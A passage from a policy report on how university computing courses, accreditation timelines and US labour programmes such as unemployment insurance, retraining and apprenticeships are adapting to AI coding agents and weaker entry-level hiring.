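Christian Kästner teaches a course on machine-learning software at Carnegie Mellon University, usually to 100 to 170 students. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, reports that AI agents became able to complete every assignment. The learning goals have hardly changed, but Kästner now tests understanding through exams, conversations with teaching assistants and recorded video demonstrations instead of work done at home. Kästner admits that some of these changes go against the research on good teaching.

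In Mahmoud and colleagues' survey, 84% of educators reported starting, increasing or considering oral exams and interviews, and 66% reported the same for supervised work in class. Some were probably only considering these changes, because only 78% said they had modified their assessments at all. Most respondents (71%) would accept AI-written code from a student who fully understood it.

Supervised exams are the simplest way to find out what students can do alone, and a department can run them for hundreds of people. But a two-hour exam can't show whether a student can design a large system or keep a project going for a month.

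*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Utah State University course that let 96 beginners use AI freely on their assignments. After each weekly assignment, every student had a 15-minute interview, usually with a teaching assistant, who asked how the code worked and why the student had written it that way. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade, and a student who missed it got zero for the whole assignment.

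The interviews took 24 hours a week, or just over two hours for each of the course's 11 teaching assistants if shared equally. A class of 1,000 would need 250 hours a week. Utah State also cancelled one of the course's three weekly classes to make time and moved the lectures to video. The NUS–Google report describes oral exams as hard to scale for this reason, but cites research on AI systems that conduct them at low cost. If these systems work well, cost will be less of an obstacle, although a student taking such an exam at home could get help from another AI.

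Some instructors grade the process as well as the result. Brown University's *Syllabus and Policies* describes a small-group course with no exams, in which first- and second-year students build software with AI agents. Students submit transcripts of their AI sessions, keep a journal and discuss each other's code. Programming assignments, journals, code reviews and discussion count equally toward the grade. Students must write the journals without AI because the instructors want to know what the students themselves have noticed.

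Students can fake process records more easily than a live explanation. The Texas course grades the history of code changes, but according to its syllabus, AI can help students make the frequent updates the course requires. The course therefore also gives a seven-minute quiz without AI on each assignment, and students defend their final project in person. This combination seems better than any one method, because the project tests what students can build with an agent, while the quizzes and defence test whether they understand it.

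Larger projects alone don't solve the problem. Most of the project marks in Vadaparty and colleagues' course were close to the maximum, so they did little to distinguish between students. On the exams, Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored about eight points lower on average than others after adjustment for several other characteristics, but there was no clear gap on the projects. The projects may have been fairer, but marks so close to the maximum would hide a gap even if they weren't.

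### What the evaluations found

The best evaluations of these courses measure exam results or skill with AI.

| Evaluation | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowles and colleagues, AI with weekly interviews | 96 | Two earlier classes that banned AI | No significant difference in exam scores |
| Vadaparty and colleagues, Copilot from week 1 | 535 | Older international averages on seven questions | Similar, but 11% better at explaining code |
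| Xiao and colleagues, lessons in prompting | 431 | Four teaching methods, assigned at random | Better prompts, no difference in final exam |

At Utah State, the instructor and exam questions stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, so the scores can be compared more directly than usual. Scores on the first exam were about 2% higher after the change, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 3% on either exam. Students pasted more code, which suggests heavier use of AI, but they spent as much time on their assignments and typed about as much. Fowles and colleagues suggest that the interviews motivated students to study their code, and 90% of students said the same.

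The exams tested code tracing and conceptual understanding with multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they can't show whether students could still write a program alone. Because the course also changed its lectures and AI policy when it introduced interviews, any effect could come from the combination. Still, it is encouraging that basic exam scores held steady in a course that permits AI, after trials in which unrestricted use damaged learning.

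Vadaparty and colleagues' comparison is weaker, because the older averages come from other universities with different students. The advantage their own students showed in explaining code makes sense, since the course spent so much time on reading it. But by the end, 14% said Copilot had hindered their learning. Nearly 44% thought professional programmers used such tools only rarely or sometimes, which may be one reason students felt guilty about relying on Copilot.

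Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, ran the only randomised trial of the three. They taught beginners to ask AI for help with learning instead of for solutions, with instruction ranging from a two-sentence reminder to an exercise in several steps. Six weeks later, students still wrote better prompts, with gains of 8 percentage points from the reminder and 51 from the exercise, but final exam results did not differ between the groups. Every group received some instruction, so the trial can't show how students would have done with none.

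None of the three evaluations tested whether students could direct an AI agent through a large, unfamiliar codebase, a skill closer to what employers now want. Each evaluation also covered only one course. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) points out that short studies cannot easily separate the effects of AI's novelty from lasting changes in how students use it.

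### AI courses for other students

While fewer students choose computing degrees, many in other subjects want to learn about AI. Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *The computer science major is dying* that Virginia Commonwealth University has an AI minor for students outside computing, whose students include psychology, music and biology majors. Purdue University has made AI a graduation requirement, and Ohio State University requires all students to become fluent in using it. At Northwestern University, computing staff hired during the enrolment boom now teach more students from other departments.

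The University of Washington plans to start a minor in spring 2027 on how AI relates to students' main subjects, led by an anthropologist and a computer scientist, according to GeekWire's *Not just for coders*. The argument for such minors is that a biologist who can build a simple tool with an AI agent already knows what the tool should do, while a computing graduate might take months to learn that. Murtaza Ali, a computing-education researcher at Washington, warned in Hollingsworth's report that students who let AI write their code may also rely on it instead of understanding the work themselves, and graduate without knowing the basic ideas of their own field.

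Shorter courses can focus on making something that works. Johnson County Community College, near Kansas City, has offered a non-credit class in "vibe coding", where people with no technical background describe the software they want and AI writes it. Such a class may suit someone who needs a small program for a business. It prepares people much less well for a junior developer's job, because employers now emphasise review and debugging. Bootcamps that mainly teach routine coding have the same problem.

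### Can better courses create jobs?

The evaluations ended with the course and did not follow students into work. Most of the beginners who took Utah State's new course in autumn 2025 will graduate around 2029 if they finish on time. Frank and colleagues' comparison of syllabuses and graduates' jobs doesn't cover these new courses, because its syllabuses are older.

The success of a famous department's graduates would also be poor evidence that changing courses improves employment. The Allen School acknowledges in *Mythbusters computer science edition* (2025) that employers have always sought its graduates and that their experience may not reflect other people's. A better test would take universities that changed their courses in different years and check whether graduate employment improved after each change, relative to universities that had not yet made one.

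Even that test could mislead if the number of openings is fixed. Suppose ten universities each produce ten graduates, there are 80 junior jobs, and eight graduates from each university are hired. If one university improves its courses and all ten of its graduates find jobs, the other 90 graduates are left with 70 jobs instead of 72. The new curriculum looks like a success, but total employment hasn't changed. If every university copied it, each would have eight graduates hired again.

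Balazinska told GeekWire that entry-level jobs are changing, not disappearing, because some position is always the entry-level one. The last point is true by definition, but it can't be used to predict how many such positions there will be or whether a new graduate could fill them.

Better courses could increase the number of openings if they made beginners cheaper to employ. In the earlier example of a junior and a senior who both use AI, saving one hour of supervision made the junior the cheaper choice. A graduate who tests an agent's work properly and submits a small, clear change could plausibly save a senior that hour. Training in review and debugging is therefore more likely to create jobs than training in prompting alone, a skill experienced developers can also learn. Better training would help graduates much less if firms were hiring less because of high interest rates or weak demand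 for software.

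## How quickly education and labour institutions can adjust

A course that makes beginners cheaper to employ helps only after students have taken it and graduated. A lecturer acting alone can change next week's homework, but a new degree can take one to four years to approve and about four more to produce its first graduates. Coding agents were new products in 2025 and were finishing week-long tasks by November 2026. Labour institutions can sometimes move faster, but most American help for displaced workers goes to people who have lost a job, which excludes many of the affected young people because they have never had one.

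### Approving courses and degrees

Montana State University's *Course and Program Submission Deadlines* allows one semester for approving a special-topics course, which lets a department try out new material, and two for a permanent course. A department that misses the 1 October deadline for an autumn course must wait until the following spring. The University of Missouri–Kansas City's *Timelines to Approval by Program Type* and UNC Charlotte's *Planning and Establishing New Degree Programs* (2025) estimate how long larger changes take. Two majors at the University of California, Los Angeles took longer still, according to its student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2023).

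| Change | University | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Special-topics course or minor course change | Montana State | 1 semester |
| New permanent course or major course change | Montana State | 2 semesters |
| Major change to a degree | Montana State | 3 semesters |
| New specialism within a degree | UMKC | 3 months |
| New minor | UMKC | 6 months |
| New major | UMKC | 18 months |
| New degree | UNC Charlotte | 14 to 25 months or more |
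| Disability studies and music industry majors | UCLA | 2.5 and 4 years |

At UNC Charlotte, consultation takes one to three months and drafting takes two to three. Faculty committees then need five to seven months, and the state university system needs six to twelve months or more. Budgeting can add to the delay, as it did at UCLA, where it took an academic year for the music industry major. A computing department that reorganises courses its staff already teach should have an easier time than one that has to hire.

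Pilot courses avoid most of this. Harvard first offered a course on software engineering with generative AI in spring 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson. *AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes a similar course that the institute has tried out as a special-topics course. Brown's course on coding agents ran in spring 2026, about a year after Claude Code's launch. For one assignment, students asked agents for a version of Tetris in which the pieces rise, and the agents made mistakes they did not make with the ordinary game.

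About 80 students applied for roughly 20 places in an experimental course, according to Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026). The department planned another experimental course for complete beginners that autumn, and wanted to review the results before changing much else. A pilot can therefore start within a year but leave most of a department's students unaffected for several more years.

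### Retraining lecturers

In a 2024 survey cited in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), 75% of computing instructors thought generative AI should change what their courses aimed to teach, but only 35% had built it into a course. Lecturers in other subjects had adopted it less. In a global survey from early 2025, 88% used AI sparingly or not at all, although 86% expected to use it in teaching eventually.

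Grading has changed faster than course content. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, which found that many instructors now gave less weight to take-home work and more to supervised exams and student engagement. Instructors had little choice but to change grading because AI agents could do the homework, but they could still teach from outdated lectures.

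Participants in the NUS-Google Workshops identified staff time as the main obstacle to teaching reform. They proposed a shared, moderated collection of tested assignments, small grants for contributors, and more staff for labour-intensive grading. The collection could save a great deal of time, since hundreds of departments are now rewriting much the same introductory exercises.

Hazzan argues on BLOG@CACM that for years computing departments ignored employers' requests for broader skills because enrolment stayed strong. Enrolment is now falling, which gives departments a reason to change and smaller classes in which to test changes. But departments could also lose staff they need if their university ties their budget to student numbers.

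### Accreditation and curriculum guidelines

ABET, a nonprofit organisation, accredits individual degree programmes in computing and engineering only at a university's request. ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* (2026) requires a full review of each accredited programme at least every six years. Between reviews, a university must notify ABET of any change that might affect whether a programme meets the criteria. Reviewers then have 60 business days, about three months, to recommend either leaving the accreditation in place or visiting immediately at the programme's expense.

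Changing the criteria takes much longer. In July 2026, ABET's computing commission proposed that all accredited computing programmes cover the responsible use of AI. CSAB (2026), which represents computing societies within ABET, says that final action will come in autumn 2027, after a year of public comment. CSAB also reports that ABET approved changes to its general computing criteria in October 2025 and applied them to reviews from autumn 2026. With a similar gap of about a year, the AI requirement would apply from autumn 2028, and a programme reviewed in autumn 2027 might not face a full review under it until autumn 2033.

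In February 2025, after reviewing public comments, CSAB's board decided not to advance criteria that would have required computer science degrees to include substantial coverage of AI and software engineering.

Accreditation criteria for specialised AI degrees are on a faster schedule. ABET published draft criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning in October 2025, and its computing commission approved them in July 2026. According to CSAB, the final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027 if approved.

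A new degree also needs at least one graduate before its first review. A four-year programme that starts in autumn 2027 would have its first graduates in spring 2031 and could be reviewed that autumn, with a decision by August 2032. Accreditation can cover some earlier graduates. Boston College announced the accreditation of an engineering degree in September 2026, about five years after launching it, and the accreditation is backdated to 2024, according to its *Human-Centered Engineering program earns accreditation* (2026).

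ABET's criteria are minimum standards, so a department can teach students to check code written by an AI agent well before anyone requires it. The long cycle mainly delays change at departments that wait for a requirement.

National guidelines have moved slowly as well. ACM and its partners usually update their computer science curriculum every ten years. They began the latest edition, CS2023, in 2021 and released it in June 2024, according to ACM's *World's Leading Technology Associations Publish Comprehensive Curricular Guidelines for Computer Science* (2024). Work started before ChatGPT existed and finished before coding agents were in common use. ACM published the guidelines online so that it could revise them more often. By February 2026, Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues were already reconsidering them in a conference contribution, *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light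 of Generative AI* (2026).

### A student who started in autumn 2022

The effect of these delays is clearest for a student who started a four-year computing degree in autumn 2022 and graduated in spring 2026.

| Year of study | AI coding tools | Courses and standards |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2022–23 | ChatGPT appears in November; assistants suggest lines of code or single functions | ACM and its partners are still drafting CS2023 |
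| Second, 2023–24 | Assistants spread through large companies | CS2023 appears in June |
| Third, 2024–25 | Developers start using coding agents | Harvard offers its first course on AI-assisted engineering; CSAB's board drops the broader AI requirement |
| Fourth, 2025–26 | By February, the best agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours | Brown pilots its course on agents with about 20 students |

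If the student's university had reacted as soon as ChatGPT appeared, it could have proposed a special-topics course by 1 February 2023 and, on Montana State's calendar, run it that autumn, in the student's second year. The course would have taught people to work with a chatbot, but by graduation the student would have needed to know how to supervise an agent. By UNC Charlotte's estimates, a new degree would have been approved between early 2024 and early 2025, admitted its first students in autumn 2024 or 2025, and produced its first graduates in 2028 or 2029, far too late for this student.

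The student's first-year lessons on loops, data structures and testing stayed useful, but exercises in writing routine code and advice about particular tools went out of date.

The same arithmetic can help a department decide where to put new material. Under Montana State's calendar, a permanent first-year course proposed by February 2027 could start in spring 2028. Most of its students would graduate in 2031, more than four years after the proposal. A special-topics course for final-year students, proposed the same month, could run in autumn 2027, and its students would graduate about 15 months after the proposal. Instruction in a particular tool therefore belongs near the end of a degree, where it has less time to go out of date and staff can replace it quickly, while the first year is better for material that a department expects to keep.

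### Help for people who never had a job

American unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage. To qualify, people generally need enough earnings in a recent "base period", usually about a year, and must have lost their job through no fault of their own. A graduate who is laid off after 18 months as a junior developer can usually claim, but a classmate who spent the same 18 months applying for such jobs without success gets nothing, although AI may have affected both equally.

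Other federal help has a similar gap. Funds for "dislocated workers" mainly serve people who have been laid off or given notice. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which funded retraining and income support, required a job loss linked to foreign trade and stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. An unemployed graduate can still use public job-search services, but programmes that pay for training often give priority to people on low incomes or public assistance.

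Unemployment insurance can cover new graduates, as it does in Denmark, where they can claim a reduced benefit even without previous earnings if they join an unemployment fund soon after finishing their course. The usual objections are the cost and the risk that people search for work less urgently. A lower, time-limited benefit reduces both problems but gives less help in a long hiring slump.

Congress can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, it created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered some people whose new job had fallen through because of the pandemic. Congress could tie that benefit to an obvious event, but a graduate whom no firm hired usually can't show that AI was the reason. A benefit for new entrants would therefore work better if it didn't require proof of the cause.

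### Retraining and apprenticeships

General retraining has a mixed record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the main federal programmes for adults and dislocated workers. Adding access to training funds to help from employment counsellors did not raise earnings within 30 months. Many people without access to the funds got training anyway, so the trial is weaker evidence about the effect of training itself.

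Sector-based programmes have done better. They screen applicants, train them for jobs in one industry and work closely with its employers. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. The gains came largely from moving people into better-paid jobs, not just from getting more of them into work.

Year Up, a programme for people aged 18 to 24, comes closer to addressing the problem of a missing first job. Participants spend about six months training for jobs, including in IT, and six months as interns. Fein and Hamadyk (2018), in *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*, found that soon after the programme, quarterly earnings were $1,895 (53%) higher than in a randomly chosen comparison group. The programme cost about $28,000 per person, and employers who took interns paid much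 of that.

These results apply only partly to software graduates. Most participants had low incomes and no degree, so training let them get jobs they otherwise couldn't. Computing graduates already have the qualification but lack experience. The trials also took place before generative AI, when the employers involved had entry-level vacancies to fill. If AI has reduced the number of junior posts, a training programme may mostly change who gets them. The internship is the most promising part because it provides experience that a university course can't fully imitate.

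Apprenticeships go further by combining a job with training. Reed, Liu and colleagues (2012) studied registered apprenticeships in ten US states and estimated that participants earned $6,595 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar nonparticipants. Participants were not randomly chosen, and many worked in construction and other trades, so the figure is a poor forecast for software. Apprenticeships do address the reason firms stop training beginners, since apprentices usually accept lower pay at first and the government covers part of the cost in some schemes.

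### Proposals for entry-level work

*Reporting AI-related job losses.* Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. If passed, it would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs due to AI and posts left unfilled because of it. In March 2025, New York began asking employers on its mass-layoff notices whether automation had contributed. That form covers only layoffs, so it doesn't capture firms that simply stop recruiting.

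The main objection is that employers may not know the cause, or may prefer a convenient one. SIEPR reports that some layoffs attributed to AI seem intended to free up money for AI investment or to undo pandemic overhiring. Entry-level jobs that were never opened are even harder to count, because managers have no vacancy to report. Regular data on hires by age and occupation would be more useful than companies' explanations.

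Britain already subsidises the hiring of young people by exempting employers from most national insurance contributions for workers under 21 and apprentices under 25. Many computing graduates are too old for the first exemption and qualify for the second only if they take an apprenticeship. Sweden tried a broader cut, reducing the payroll tax on young workers from about 31% to 15%. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) estimated that this raised youth employment by two to three percentage points.

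A subsidy of slightly more than $20,000 per junior would also correct the training problem described earlier, in which training a junior came to cost a firm $20,000 more than it could expect to get back. But if the government pays the subsidy for every junior and three in four would have been hired anyway, each additional trainee costs more than $80,000 in public money. Paying only for hires above a firm's usual number would reduce the waste but favour firms that were already growing.

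*Apprenticeship targets.* In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to plan for more than one million new apprentices a year. The order can't provide money that Congress has not approved or require software companies to hire apprentices. The target may also encourage growth in trades that already have apprenticeships, where expansion is easiest.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and IBM said in early 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Both commitments are voluntary. A certificate doesn't give a beginner any experience of working in a team, so a hiring commitment is more useful, provided the company publishes how many beginners it hires and keeps.

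Administrative changes can be made within months. The US Census Bureau revised its business survey in November 2025 to ask firms about any use of AI. A company can expand its next intern intake without new legislation, but changing who qualifies for unemployment insurance normally requires a law. An apprenticeship takes several years to produce an experienced developer.

### Disagreement about the pace of change

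How much these delays matter depends on how soon AI transforms work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, expects in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

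History gives some support to the slower view. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s but saw measurable returns only in the late 1990s, after they had also bought new software, retrained staff and reorganised work. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. That estimate is better evidence of what AI may soon be able to do than of how quickly a hospital or bank will reorganise around it.

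Both forecasts could therefore be right for a while. An AI system might outperform the best researchers in 2027 while a hospital still took two years to approve it for use with patient records. The forecasts differ on whether such a system would also remove obstacles to its adoption, for example by connecting itself to old software and training the staff. Software is probably among the first fields where it could, because developers already work with digital files and many of their employers have adopted AI coding tools.

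For a course designed now, the two views have different implications:

| Choice | If organisations set the pace | If AI can replace top researchers in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent course built around one agent | Needs frequent rewriting | May be obsolete before it starts |
| Specification, testing and code review | Useful in many first jobs | Useful until AI checks software better than people do |
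| New four-year degree in directing agents | Could suit employers when its first students graduate in 2032 or 2033 | Prepares students for jobs that may have changed completely |
| Paid placement during the degree | Supplies experience that firms now offer less often | Gets students into work while junior posts still exist |
| Easy transfer between subjects | Helps students who chose badly | Helps many more students change plans |

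Short pilots, paid placements and easy transfers are the safest choices under both views, because they are useful soon and inexpensive for a university to change. Teaching specification and testing is also reasonable under both, though it would stay useful for less time under the faster one. A new four-year degree depends much more on the slower view being right. A department could reduce that risk by starting with a specialism inside its existing degree, which UMKC estimates it can approve in about three months.

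The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of AI progress are among the fastest, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If that happened and employers adopted the AI quickly, curriculum changes such as a better testing course would do little for graduates' employment, and income support would matter much more. A benefit open to people without previous earnings would help both in that case and in an ordinary hiring slump.
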